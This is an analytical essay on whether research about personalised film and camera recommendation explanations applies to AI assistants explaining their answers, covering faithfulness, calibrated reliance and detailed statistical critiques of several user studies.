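# Do findings on personalised movie explanations carry over to AI assistants that explain their own answers?

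## Personalised explanations, effort and reliance

A recommender system is software that picks items, such as films, that a user is likely to want. Shops, music apps and streaming services use them, and some add a line or two explaining why each pick might suit the user. Researchers have tested such explanations for more than two decades, often with films, because most people can judge a film suggestion without training. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now explain their output too. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, and they usually give reasons, steps or sources with their answers.

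Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, found that film viewers like explanations that refer to films they have already seen, though too much detail can feel redundant. Film suggestions and factual answers go wrong in different ways, so it is less safe than it looks to infer that an AI assistant should also use what it knows about the user in its explanations.

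In *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, Balog and Radlinski (2020) asked people to describe their taste in films, then had other people recommend a film to them and explain why. One person recommended *A Quiet Place* because the recipient seemed to enjoy suspense and plot twists, and the film has a lot of both. This explanation is personalised, meaning that it refers to facts about the user. The recipient may be disappointed by the film, but only their own taste could make the recommendation wrong.

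The example of an AI assistant comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The assistant was asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. It answered no, explaining that Brazil has roughly 213 million people and the continent about 440 million, which makes 48%. One version of the explanation added links to sources, including the CIA's World Factbook. The explanation doesn't refer to the reader. Whether the answer is correct doesn't depend on who reads it, and a reader who doesn't know the populations can't judge it by their own taste.

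### Arguing for an answer and reporting where it came from

An "explanation" here can mean either reasons to think the film is suitable or the answer is true, or a report of how the system arrived at its output. Balog and Radlinski keep "explanation" for the honest report and use "justification" for a plausible reason that may have no connection with the algorithm. Most people, including most researchers, use "explanation" for both.

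An explanation can be useful to a user without describing how the system chose its recommendation. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, give the example "It is a funny comedy". That may be just what a viewer needs to know, even if the system picked the film by collaborative filtering, which uses many users' ratings and needs no information about whether a film is funny. Amazon's line about what other customers also bought does describe the method, but gives the shopper little information about the product.

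Kim and colleagues also use "explanation" in the arguing sense, to mean details that support an answer, whether or not the model used them to reach it. The population figures are a good argument for "no" even if the model did no such division. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities that readers tend to confuse: plausibility (the explanation seems coherent and understandable), utility (it helps users with their task) and faithfulness (it describes what actually produced the output). A readable, persuasive text can still lack faithfulness or utility.

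A sound argument is arguably enough for the Brazil question, since anyone can look up the figures. Faithfulness matters more when users cannot check the argument and must instead judge whether the process behind the answer is trustworthy. A personalised explanation often combines an argument for the answer with an account of that process. "Because you liked suspense films" reads as a description of how the system chose the film. If the system used something else, the viewer is misled about how it works, though the film may still be good.

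### Seven aims, and how they collide

Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims that an explanation in a recommender system can serve. Balog and Radlinski turned each aim into a statement for users to rate. The right-hand column paraphrases these statements.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | What users rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | I understand the basis of the recommendation |
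| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | I could give feedback on how well it understood my tastes |
| Trust | Raise confidence in the system | It helps me trust the recommendation |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | I can tell how much I will like the film |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | It makes me want to watch |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | I can decide more quickly |
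| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | It makes picking a recommendation easier |

Persuasiveness and effectiveness conflict when an explanation persuades someone to choose a film they will not enjoy. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) tried to quantify this conflict in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*. They had 129 people repeatedly choose among three films they had not seen. Recommender algorithms had ranked one film as most suitable for that person, one as middling and one as least suitable. Each explanation consisted of four short points from reviews, such as "full of action" or "predictable". In the neutral version, two points were good and two were bad. The researchers then slanted one film's explanation by making three or all four points good.

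When the explanation was slanted towards the least suitable film, people chose that film 38% of the time, up from 32%. The margins of error are 9 and 7 points, so this result is weak evidence on its own. The middling film gained far more when the explanation favoured it, rising from 28% to 42%. The experiment shows that a few favourable words can change people's choices, but not how many of those choices people would have regretted, because nobody watched the films and "least suitable" was the algorithms' guess.

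*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that a more transparent explanation may not raise trust if users cannot understand it or if it reveals behaviour they dislike. When it reveals such behaviour, losing trust may be the correct reaction. An explanation written to sell has to emphasise whatever promotes sales, as *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) notes, and that may not be what drove the recommendation.

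Asking users about all seven aims may not settle such conflicts, because the seven ratings in Balog and Radlinski's data were all at least moderately correlated, and five of them (persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency) formed a group. When people judged films one at a time, explanations written to persuade averaged 2.86 out of 4 on persuasiveness, while those written to help with a good decision averaged 3.27. With around 30 ratings in each group, the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that explanations written for an aim score higher on it. A high score for "helps me tell how much I will like the film" may mean little more than that the person liked the explanation. Feng and colleagues took their questions from the same set.

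### Two meanings of "more context"

Feng and colleagues advise designers to "balance personalization and cognitive effort". To apply this advice to an assistant, designers need to know what they would be adding, and "more context" has two meanings.

An explanation can include more facts about the user, such as films they have seen, tastes they have stated or things they told the assistant last week. It can also include more supporting material, meaning the reasons, steps or sources that back up an answer, whether or not they refer to the user. An explanation can have plenty of one and none of the other. An answer about Brazil that gives figures and links, for example, has supporting material but nothing personal. "You like suspense, so try this" is personal but has almost no supporting material beyond that. In Balog and colleagues' film experiment, algorithms chose the films for each person,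 but the text about a given film was the same for everyone in a given condition, so the text itself was not personalised.

The distinction between personal details and supporting reasons hardly matters for films, because facts about the user are the reasons. Whether a film suits someone depends on their taste, and their past viewing is evidence of it. With an assistant, the distinction matters more for some questions than others. Brazil's share of the population is the same whoever asks, so a personal detail would be decoration or, at best, make the figures easier to grasp. If someone asks whether a painkiller is safe to take, their other medicines are among the reasons, and an answer that leaves them out may be wrong for that person. Researchers who find that people prefer "personalised" answers need to specify whether the personal details supported the answer or only changed its presentation.

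### Reading and checking

There are also different kinds of effort. Reading effort is the work of reading and understanding an explanation, and it grows mainly with length and difficulty. Feng and colleagues limited their film explanations to 100 words, partly to limit this effort. Tintarev and Masthoff warn that mentioning many features of an item slows the decision.

Checking effort is the work of finding out whether the explanation is right. The Brazil explanation takes perhaps half a minute to read, but checking it means finding two population figures in a trusted source and dividing one by the other. Checking an explanation of a tax question or a long piece of code could take hours. Checking effort doesn't necessarily rise or fall with reading effort. A link to the right page adds almost nothing to read but makes checking much easier, whereas three more paragraphs of fluent argument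 may leave the check as hard as before.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people claims with an AI system's verdict on each. Some participants also got a written explanation, and all could open the two documents behind the verdict. People relied on the documents in every condition, but used them less often when they had a written explanation. So an explanation can replace checking the documents, which is fine when the explanation is right.

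In ordinary use, assistants often don't give users the sources they would need to check an answer. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. Of the assistants' answers, 31.9% used wording that invokes research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% included a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the method for detecting such wording was right only about two thirds of the time in a small audit, and the saved records may lack some links that users saw. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges, though some of the other users may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it.

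Explanations of film suggestions take little effort to check. A viewer knows at once whether she has seen the films an explanation mentions, and that helps her judge the suggestion. When an assistant explains its answer, the user can check only the personal part this quickly. "You told me you're running a marathon in April" may be accurate even if the training plan that follows is bad. If the assistant gets the personal part right, people may be less inclined to check the rest.

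### Trust, reliance and two acceptance rates

Trust is an attitude to a system, which researchers usually measure with a rating, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's output. In the fact-checking experiment, participants rated their trust and also chose, for each claim, between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Warren and colleagues found that people who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more, while those who trusted it less tended to rely more on the documents. Trust is therefore somewhat related to how people make a decision, but a trust rating is not a substitute for measuring the decision, because someone who distrusts a system may still use its verdict if they don't have time to do anything else.

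The goal is calibrated reliance, which most papers call appropriate reliance. It means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. More reliance is not an improvement in itself, because it can include overreliance, which is accepting incorrect outputs. Measuring calibrated reliance takes two rates, the share of correct outputs that the user accepts and the share of incorrect ones. A single figure can hide the difference between these rates, as an invented example shows.

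Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct. With a plain explanation, a user accepts 72 of the correct answers and 14 of the wrong ones. With a more appealing explanation, the same user accepts 78 of the correct answers and 19 of the wrong ones. A right decision is accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Plain explanation | More appealing explanation |
|---|---|---|
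| Correct answers accepted, of 80 | 72 (90%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 14 (70%) | 19 (95%) |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 72 + 6 = 78 | 78 + 1 = 79 |

The appealing explanation leads to slightly more right decisions, but the user accepts 19 errors instead of 14 and has nearly stopped telling good answers from bad. Accepting every answer without reading it would have given 80 right decisions.

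With the appealing explanation, the user accepts six more correct answers and five more wrong ones, so it is better overall only if accepting a wrong answer does less than 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That may well be true for trivia but is hard to believe for drug doses.

The share of right decisions also depends on how often the assistant is right. It equals pa + (1 − p)(1 − b), where p is the share of correct answers, a is the acceptance rate for correct answers and b is the acceptance rate for wrong ones. If users behave as in the table but only half the answers are correct, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, right decisions fall from 60% to about 51%. The same explanation would look mildly helpful in one study and harmful in another, even if it changed the two acceptance rates by the same amount in both.

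*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that people who accept a correct answer may have known it already, so acceptance alone does not show that the system influenced them. Most of the experiments therefore have people decide once alone and again after seeing the advice. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right keep their answer when the advice is incorrect. Kim and colleagues instead used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test could answer unaided.

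### What carrying over would require

For the film findings to hold for assistants, people would have to give the same higher ratings to an assistant's explanations that refer to them personally, even when the personal detail is irrelevant to the answer. The explanations would also have to require the same effort. In the film studies, nearly all the effort is reading, so a rule about when detail becomes tiring could hold for reading an assistant's explanations without predicting how much checking people will do or give up.

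Calibrated reliance is the harder requirement to meet. Personalised explanations would have to change the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers in a particular way, and the film studies would have to have predicted that change. Their closest measure of acceptance is willingness to watch, which Feng and colleagues measured, but it combines films the viewer would enjoy with films they would not. In the example above, that is like knowing only that the user went from accepting 86 answers to accepting 97. Effectiveness is a better candidate when researchers measure it by how well an explanation helps people predict what they will think of a film after seeing it. An explanation that makes viewers expect too much of films they go on to dislike has a similar effect, in a harmless setting, to the appealing explanation that led the user to accept five more wrong answers.

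## A 2026 experiment on movie explanations that cite the viewer's history

The advice to balance personalisation against cognitive effort comes from a single experiment, which Feng and colleagues published in final form in May 2026 after earlier preprints. They compared film recommendations that had no explanation, a generic explanation or a "contextualised" explanation, which was personalised to viewers using only their viewing history, not their stated preferences. The experiment had 759 participants, far more than the experiments on language-model explanations by Silva and colleagues (94) and Lubos and colleagues (97). It gives fairly good evidence that mentioning films people have seen makes a recommendation seem easier to understand and trust, but almost no evidence on how much detail is too much.

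### Choosing the films

Feng and colleagues recruited US adults through Cint, a survey platform, and sampled them to match the national population. Of the 1,401 people who finished the survey, they kept 759, whose mean age was 53. They dropped people who failed an attention check, admitted to answering at random or answered the rating questions in under about six seconds. Some of these checks came after participants read the recommendations, so a dull or confusing text could have influenced who stayed in the sample. The three groups ended up with nearly equal numbers of ratings (918, 911 and 911), which makes a large imbalance unlikely.

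Participants first ticked the films they had seen on a list of ten popular ones, and each ticked film started a chain of recommendations. If a viewer ticked film A, the system recommended film B, which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023, had picked using A. If she had also seen B, the system added it to her history and recommended film C, which the model had picked using A and B. The chain ended at the first film she had not seen, or after four recommendations.

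People rated only films they had not seen, as Balog and Radlinski had advised after finding that people score an explanation differently when they already know the film. The chains produced 2,740 ratings, about 3.6 per person. The researchers generated every recommendation in advance, along with both a generic and a contextualised explanation for each film, so differences between the groups should come from the text and not from the choice of film.

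For each film, participants answered nine questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Eight of the questions fed into three scores, which the researchers named after kinds of need that media can satisfy:

- Cognitive needs: transparency, trust and scrutability.
- Affective needs: persuasiveness and satisfaction.
- Utilitarian needs: effectiveness, efficiency and helpfulness.

The ninth question was how willing they were to watch the film.

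### What each group read

GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to use clear, straightforward language and to write three pieces of text: the film's title, year and director; a summary of at most 40 words; and an explanation of at most 100 words. For a generic explanation, the prompt included the film's name and the instruction to "write a recommendation explanation". For a contextualised one, the prompt also included the viewer's history and the instruction "Highlight how the recommendation directly appeals to the provided viewing history."

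Feng and colleagues give example explanations for *Interstellar*. In the contextualised version, the film is "'Inception' meets the vastness of the cosmos", and its quest has "the raw survival instinct seen in 'Gladiator'" and action like that of *Mad Max: Fury Road*. In the generic version, the film is "like a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness" and has "more emotional father-daughter moments than a daddy-daughter dance".

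These texts differ in more than their use of the viewer's history. The generic one is much jokier, so anyone who finds the burrito irritating could prefer the other text for its tone rather than its personalisation. Comparisons with famous films may also be informative even if the viewer hasn't seen them. A cleaner test would use two explanations in the same style, one comparing the recommended film with films the viewer has seen and the other comparing it with equally famous films she hasn't seen.

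The paper does not explicitly describe what the no-explanation group read. They almost certainly saw the title, year, director and short summary, which are what remains of the model's three-part output without the explanation. The survey questions also refer to "the text", which would make little sense if there had been none.

The no-explanation group probably read around 50 words per film, while the others read up to 150. The contextualised group therefore differed from the no-explanation group in both the amount of reading and the personal content. The researchers roughly matched the length of the contextualised and generic explanations, but these differed in tone as well as personal content. Neither comparison isolates the effect of mentioning the viewer's own films.

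### Results

These are the average ratings in the published paper.

| Score (1 to 7) | No explanation | Generic | Contextualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive needs | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Affective needs | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Utilitarian needs | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Intention to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

Feng and colleagues first compared the groups in pairs using Mann–Whitney tests, which check whether ratings in one group tend to be higher than in another. Contextualised explanations did significantly better than both generic explanations and no explanation on cognitive needs, affective needs and intention to watch. On utilitarian needs, they did significantly better than no explanation but not generic explanations. Generic explanations did no better than no explanation on any of the three needs, and people who read them were less willing to watch the film than people who got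 no explanation.

The pairwise tests treat all 2,740 ratings as independent, but each person gave several, and one person's ratings tend to be similar. The researchers therefore also fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for some participants giving higher ratings overall than others. The model adjusts for factors including age, gender, education, how often people watch films and how useful they find recommender systems.

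| Score | Contextualised minus no explanation | Standard error | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive needs | 0.418 | 0.102 | Yes |
| Affective needs | 0.166 | 0.100 | No |
| Utilitarian needs | 0.165 | 0.097 | No |
| Intention to watch | 0.277 | 0.127 | Yes |

The estimated differences are close to the differences between the raw averages, but the uncertainty is different. In an earlier preprint, Feng and colleagues gave confidence intervals that treat the ratings as independent, which imply a standard error of about 0.06 for the difference in cognitive needs. The mixed-effects model in the same preprint gives a standard error of 0.099. The model's figure is the better guide because it doesn't treat four ratings from one person as ratings from four people.

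The effect on cognitive needs is clear but modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. The effect on intention to watch is about a sixth of a standard deviation, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.53, so it could be negligible. When people got no explanation, they rated their willingness to watch 0.415 lower for comedies than for adventure films, so the kind of film mattered more than whether the text mentioned the viewer's history.

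The gain in intention looks larger when contextualised explanations are compared with generic ones, but only one side of that comparison had the space burrito. The model's estimate for generic explanations is 0.232 below no explanation (not significant), which puts contextualised explanations about 0.51 above generic ones.

The affective result is less secure than the published abstract suggests. In the earlier preprint, Feng and colleagues reported 2,732 ratings from the same 759 people. Contextualised explanations averaged 5.02 on affective needs and no explanation averaged 4.97, which was not a significant difference. In the published paper, the contextualised average is 5.19. That group has seven fewer ratings than in the preprint, but removing seven ratings could have raised the average to about 5.05 at most, so something else in the data or scoring must have changed. The published paper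 does not explain the change. Between the two versions, the contextualised averages rose by about 0.16 on every score, and those of the other two groups rose by about half as much.

The gain in cognitive needs is significant in both the pairwise tests and the model in both versions, while the affective gain is significant only in the published pairwise tests. The researchers seem to have been unsure about the affective gain. The published abstract lists affective needs among the benefits, but the discussion section still describes the explanations as insufficient for affective and utilitarian needs.

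### The repeat with Claude

Feng and colleagues ran the experiment again with 140 people and texts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model by the AI company Anthropic. The averages again run from no explanation to generic to contextualised:

| Score (1 to 7) | No explanation | Generic | Contextualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive needs | 4.94 | 4.95 | 5.28 |
| Affective needs | 4.89 | 4.95 | 5.20 |
| Utilitarian needs | 5.30 | 5.31 | 5.49 |
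| Intention to watch | 4.62 | 4.58 | 4.98 |

The pattern resembles the one in the main experiment, but none of the differences between groups is significant in the published model, which isn't surprising with only 329 ratings. The standard error for cognitive needs is 0.255, so even if the true effect were 0.418, a repeat of this size would give a significant result only a little more than a third of the time.

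In the earlier preprint, Feng and colleagues used a simpler statistical model for the same repeat, and the contextualised explanations had significant effects on cognitive needs (0.509), affective needs (0.534) and intention (0.730). A result that loses significance when a few terms are added to the model is weak support. The repeat fits the main finding and gives some reason to think that the finding doesn't depend on GPT-4 Turbo's style, but it would not be convincing alone.

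### Whether more history helps

The published paper adds a variable, the number of films (one to four) in the viewing history behind each recommendation. Its coefficients are all positive and significant: 0.048 for cognitive needs, 0.069 for affective needs, 0.044 for utilitarian needs and 0.101 for intention to watch. Feng and colleagues conclude that richer context improves people's perceptions of the explanation, but describe the effects as relatively small.

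The researchers did not assign the number of films in an explanation at random. A viewer got an explanation with three or four films because she had already seen the first two or three that the model recommended. She probably likes that sort of film and would be more willing to watch another regardless of the explanation. The recommended film also differs, since the fourth film in a chain is never the same as the first. The analysis adjusts for how often people watch films in general, but not for how much they like a particular kind, such as space adventures.

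A more basic problem is that the coefficient covers all three groups. People in the no-explanation and generic groups also had viewing histories of different lengths, but they saw no text that mentioned them. If citing more films in an explanation helps, the benefit should appear only in the contextualised group. The model would need an interaction between history length and explanation type to let the effect of history length differ between groups, but it doesn't include one.

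Quite different sets of effects could therefore produce the same coefficient. If we assume for simplicity that history lengths varied about equally in the three groups, the 0.048 coefficient for cognitive needs is roughly the average of three separate effects.

| Invented case | Effect of history, no explanation | Effect of history, generic | Effect of history, contextualised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
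| Citing more films helps | 0 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.048 |
| Citing more films does nothing | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Citing more films is tiresome | 0.120 | 0.120 | −0.096 | 0.048 |

In the last case, viewers with long histories like the recommendations more, but the long list of films puts them off. This would be the overload that the researchers warn about, and their model could not detect it.

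The size of the coefficient is also hard to interpret because the researchers don't state in the paper whether they standardised the variable. They probably did, in which case 0.048 is the effect of one standard deviation instead of one film. They must at least have rescaled age, because its coefficient for intention is −0.147. If that were per year, the 70-year gap between the youngest and oldest participants would lower intention by ten points on a scale where the largest possible drop is six. The model's intercepts are also close to the no-explanation averages, as we would expect if the researchers had centred the numerical variables.

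Whether the coefficients are per film or per standard deviation makes little practical difference. If they are per film, going from one film to four is associated with an increase of 0.13 to 0.30 points, depending on the score. If they are per standard deviation, and the standard deviation is 0.8 films (an assumed figure), the increase is 0.17 to 0.38 points. Both increases are small on a seven-point scale.

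In the repeat with Claude, the coefficients for cognitive needs, utilitarian needs and intention are within 0.01 of zero, with standard errors too large to rule out the main experiment's values. The coefficient for affective needs is −0.099, which is hard to reconcile with the main experiment's 0.069. Overall, there is little reason to believe that citing four films works better than citing one.

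### Whether engaged viewers benefit most

According to the published abstract, the benefits of contextualisation are "pronounced among users with higher engagement and greater trust in the system", but the analysis doesn't show this. If it did, designers might save personalised explanations for regular users.

Feng and colleagues found that people who consider recommender systems useful gave higher ratings on every score, by 0.27 to 0.30 points, as did people who watch more films, by 0.13 to 0.18. These figures again apply to all three groups together. Suppose that enthusiasts give 5.2 without an explanation and 5.6 with a contextualised one, and that sceptics give 4.8 and 5.2. The enthusiasts' ratings are higher throughout, but enthusiasts and sceptics both gain 0.4. The model does not include the interaction between engagement and explanation type that would be needed to show that enthusiasts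 gain more.

Part of the link may come from how people use rating scales. Participants rated the usefulness of recommender systems shortly before they rated the explanations, and people who tend to give high marks would do so both times. As for "greater trust in the system", the survey didn't measure participants' trust beforehand, and its closest question was the one about usefulness.

The model includes eight interactions between engagement and the length of the viewing history. The researchers describe these as non-significant and infer that extra history helps everyone alike. But their table marks two of them as significant, both negative. Extra history went with smaller gains in utilitarian ratings among frequent film-watchers, and in affective ratings among people who find recommenders useful. Seven of the eight interactions are negative. Two results right at the significance threshold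 in eight tests are weak evidence, but they count against the claim in the abstract.

### The evidence on effort

Feng and colleagues gave their advice about cognitive effort in the preprint's abstract. The published abstract doesn't mention effort and keeps only the milder remark about redundant detail, but in the body of the paper they still recommend limiting context to prevent overload.

The researchers did not measure effort. None of the nine questions was about whether the text was tiring or hard to read. In the closest one, on efficiency, participants rated whether the text helped them decide faster, and the researchers included this rating in the utilitarian score. They timed participants to exclude those who answered too quickly, but they report no reading times.

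The design also made overload unlikely. Besides the 100-word cap, the researchers aimed for about three key features in each explanation and used no more than four films from the viewer's history. They were trying to keep the texts easy to read, and they seem to have succeeded. To find out how much detail becomes tiring, they would have needed to include some texts that were too long.

The word limit also means that a contextualised explanation citing four films has no more space than one citing a single film, so extra personal references must replace other information about the recommended film. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the writer adds personal details without cutting anything and the explanation gets longer. If an assistant remembers months of conversations, its explanations would be more likely to become tedious by growing longer than by losing other information.

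The evidence of overload comes from interviews with 30 of the participants. A 37-year-old man said, "Sometimes too much is overwhelming." A 68-year-old woman complained instead about style, finding some descriptions "a little over the top". A 39-year-old man's complaint was about spoilers. He thought the text "gave away a little more than I would normally like", though he also compared it favourably with a trailer. Neither the woman nor the 39-year-old man objected to reading about films they had seen.

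Only one interview remark in the published paper contains the word "redundant". A 61-year-old woman said, "This is becoming a little redundant, but again it explained it", and went on to describe how vividly she could picture the film. She seems to have been apologising for repeating herself rather than complaining about the explanation.

Some people wanted more detail. One interviewee quoted in the preprint by Feng and colleagues said, "The more it detailed the movie, the more it helped me decide." The five questions in the interview guide covered trust, feelings, fit with the viewer's interests, the decision to watch and the viewer's own profile. None was about length or effort, so people who complained of too much detail did so unprompted, which suggests that their irritation was real. But the researchers don't report how many people complained, or whether those people had read contextualised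 or generic texts.

It is quite plausible that too much personal detail becomes tiring, but this experiment doesn't show how much detail that takes, or even that more than a few people found it tiring.

### High ratings without an explanation

People who got a plot summary but no explanation gave an average rating of 4.94 for cognitive needs, above the scale's midpoint of 4. This score combines three statements, including "The text helps me to understand what the recommendation is based on." People therefore leaned towards agreeing with the three statements overall, although a plot summary contains nothing about why the system picked the film. They gave even higher ratings for affective and utilitarian needs.

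Balog and Radlinski, who wrote the original questionnaire, had found something similar when they tested an ordinary film synopsis from a search engine alongside their personalised explanations. The synopsis scored 3.16 out of 4 for effectiveness, the highest of any type of text when people judged films one at a time. It was statistically indistinguishable from the best explanations on six of the seven aims. The exception was transparency, where the synopsis scored 2.76 and the best explanations scored 3.37.

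One reason is that a synopsis helps. Someone who reads that a film is about astronauts looking for a new home for humanity can form a good idea of whether she wants to see it, and the effectiveness and efficiency questions are mostly about this. So the no-explanation group had reasons for and against watching the film, even though nobody had labelled them as an explanation, which would account for the small gains in utilitarian ratings. An assistant that answers a factual question with a bare "no" gives its user much less information.

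Another reason is that people find it hard to rate a text separately from the film it describes. Balog and Radlinski found much higher scores on all seven aims when people liked the recommended film or wanted to watch it. Feng and colleagues asked participants to judge the explanation rather than the film, but learned from the interviews that many had judged both together.

The wording of the statements may push ratings up further. Every statement in the film-history experiment is positive, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would give high ratings to all of them. Balog and Radlinski paired each positive statement with a negative one, such as "does not seem credible" for trust, and removed people who repeatedly contradicted themselves.

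These problems make the absolute ratings nearly meaningless, but they affect the differences between groups less. A habit of agreeing should raise ratings equally in all three groups, and all three got films from the same chains. The contextualised texts may have made the films sound more attractive, which could have raised the other ratings too. But if that fully explained the differences, the affective score, which includes wanting to watch the film, should have risen at least as much as the cognitive score, and it rose less than half as much.

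More likely, a text that mentions films the viewer has seen makes it obvious that the system used her viewing history, and people who read it agree more strongly that they know what the recommendation is based on. The synopsis in the 2020 study did badly on the same aim. So the best-supported effect in the experiment may largely be that people noticed the personalisation. They also rated their trust in the recommendation higher, but the researchers averaged trust with transparency and scrutability, so we can't tell from the 0.418 how much of the gain was trust.

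### Having seen a film and having liked it

The system had data on which films people had seen, but not on what they thought of them. Feng and colleagues chose this deliberately, to imitate a service that has little information about a new user. They nevertheless prompted GPT-4 Turbo to highlight how the new film appealed to the viewing history, which makes sense only if the viewer liked the films in it. For example, an explanation for *Ready Player One* describes the hero as an underdog who is easy to root for, like Tris from *Divergent*, and a viewer who hated *Divergent* would have got the same text.

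The researchers recognise this risk. They observe that language models tend to read viewing history as a sign of preference, and they expect people to lose trust over time in a system that credits them with tastes they don't have. The experiment could not test this prediction because it took place in a single session.

In the short run such a mistake may even be useful. Some interviewees in the preprint told Feng and colleagues that references to films they had disliked helped them rule out the recommendation. They took the resemblance as a warning, although the text presented it as a selling point, because they knew their own opinion of the older film. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject often has no comparable knowledge to rely on.

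Feng and colleagues list several other limitations. Their participants were mainly English speakers, the recommended films were mostly Western, and better language models might get different reactions. Participants could not mention niche tastes or state any preferences of their own. They learned that language models had powered all the recommendations only in the debriefing at the end, so many may have rated the texts as the work of an ordinary recommender system rather than an AI that was talking to them. Nobody watched the films, so some of the extra willingness to watch may have been for films people would not have enjoyed.

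## Personalised explanations tested against what people later thought of the film or camera

Researchers must ask people for their opinion of an item again after they have tried it to find out whether an explanation helps them choose well. Tintarev and Masthoff did this in four experiments published together in 2012, three on films and one on digital cameras. People preferred the personalised explanations in the first three experiments, but personalisation never made their expectations significantly more accurate, and for cameras it made them significantly less accurate.

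### Rating, trying and rating again

The measure comes from Bilgic and Mooney, who used it for book recommendations in 2005. It has three steps:

1. People read the explanation and rate how much they expect to like the item.
2. They try the item.
3. They rate it again.

The gap is the first rating minus the second. A viewer who expects to rate a film 6 out of 7 but then rates it 4 has a gap of +2, so she overestimated it. A gap of zero means her expectation was accurate.

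Bilgic and Mooney averaged the signed gaps, so positive and negative gaps can cancel out and make a badly misleading explanation look perfect. Here are two invented explanation styles, each tested on two films.

| | First film | Second film | Signed average | Absolute average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | expected 6, later 2 (+4) | expected 2, later 6 (−4) | 0 | 4 |
| Style B | expected 5, later 4 (+1) | expected 6, later 5 (+1) | 1 | 1 |

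Style A has the better signed average even though it led the viewer to expect the opposite of what she later thought. Bilgic and Mooney knew about this problem, so they also checked whether the first and second ratings were correlated. Tintarev and Masthoff ignored the signs and averaged the sizes of the gaps, so a lower figure is better.

Some researchers still use the signed difference. In *Concentrating on the Impact* (2023), people rated items based on an explanation and again based on a full description, and the average difference was −0.1. The paper treats values near zero as a sign of effectiveness, but style A would also produce them.

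Unlike Feng and colleagues, Tintarev and Masthoff did not rely on asking people how helpful an explanation was, because the answers may partly reflect how much people liked the explanation.

### What people read

The participants, who were university staff and students, first told the system about their tastes, such as their favourite actors, the genres they were in the mood for and the features that mattered most to them. The system then picked items at random, because Tintarev and Masthoff wanted to know whether explanations also help people recognise items they won't like.

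A program wrote the explanations by filling in short templates. Each participant got one of three kinds:

- **Baseline:** no features of the item and nothing about the user. For films, this was a sentence on whether the film was in the Internet Movie Database's list of top films. For cameras, it was a bar chart of good, middling and bad reviews.
- **Non-personalised:** features chosen without regard to the user, such as a film's genre and director.
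- **Personalised:** the features that mattered most to the user. A film explanation could name her favourite actors, or warn that the film "belongs to at least one genre you do not want to see".

The camera explanations were personalised in a weaker sense, since only the choice of facts depended on the user. The non-personalised version always gave the camera's type, brand and price. The personalised version gave the three features the participant had ranked highest, such as price, brand and zoom, but did not mention her or her preferences.

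After reading an explanation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they would like the item and how good the explanation was, or answered "no opinion". In the first three experiments, they then read Amazon reviews as a substitute for trying the item and rated it again.

### Films and cameras judged by their reviews

In all three experiments, the personalised explanations got higher ratings but led to larger gaps.

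| Experiment | People | Gap, non-personalised | Gap, personalised | Explanation rating, non-personalised | Explanation rating, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first | 46 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, second | 33 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras | 47 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |

The difference in gap was significant for cameras but not for films. The preference for personalised explanations was significant in the first film experiment and the camera experiment, but even the personalised explanations had average ratings well below the midpoint of 4.

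Tintarev and Masthoff (2008) had already described the first film experiment in *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations*, and participants' comments suggest why people liked personalisation. One participant, who had listed Stanley Kubrick as a favourite director, reported losing trust in the system when a non-personalised explanation of a Kubrick film didn't mention him. Another, who had ranked actors first, was told about a director and didn't care.

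That experiment had several flaws. Everyone saw the film's cover, and they may have learned more from it than from the explanation. The non-personalised explanations still included references to the user's preferred genres when a film belonged to one, so they were partly personalised, and Amazon's genre labels were sometimes wrong. For the second film experiment, Tintarev and Masthoff removed the covers and the references to preferred genres, and labelled the genres by hand. They also cut the number of films per person from ten to three, because the first experiment had taken about 45 minutes and may have tired people. The difference between the two kinds of explanation grew from 0.26 to 0.37 points, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

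Tintarev and Masthoff expected personalisation to work better for cameras than for films, because a camera's zoom is fixed, while a favourite actor may be good in one film and bad in the next. Instead, the disadvantage of personalisation was twice as large for cameras as in the second film experiment.

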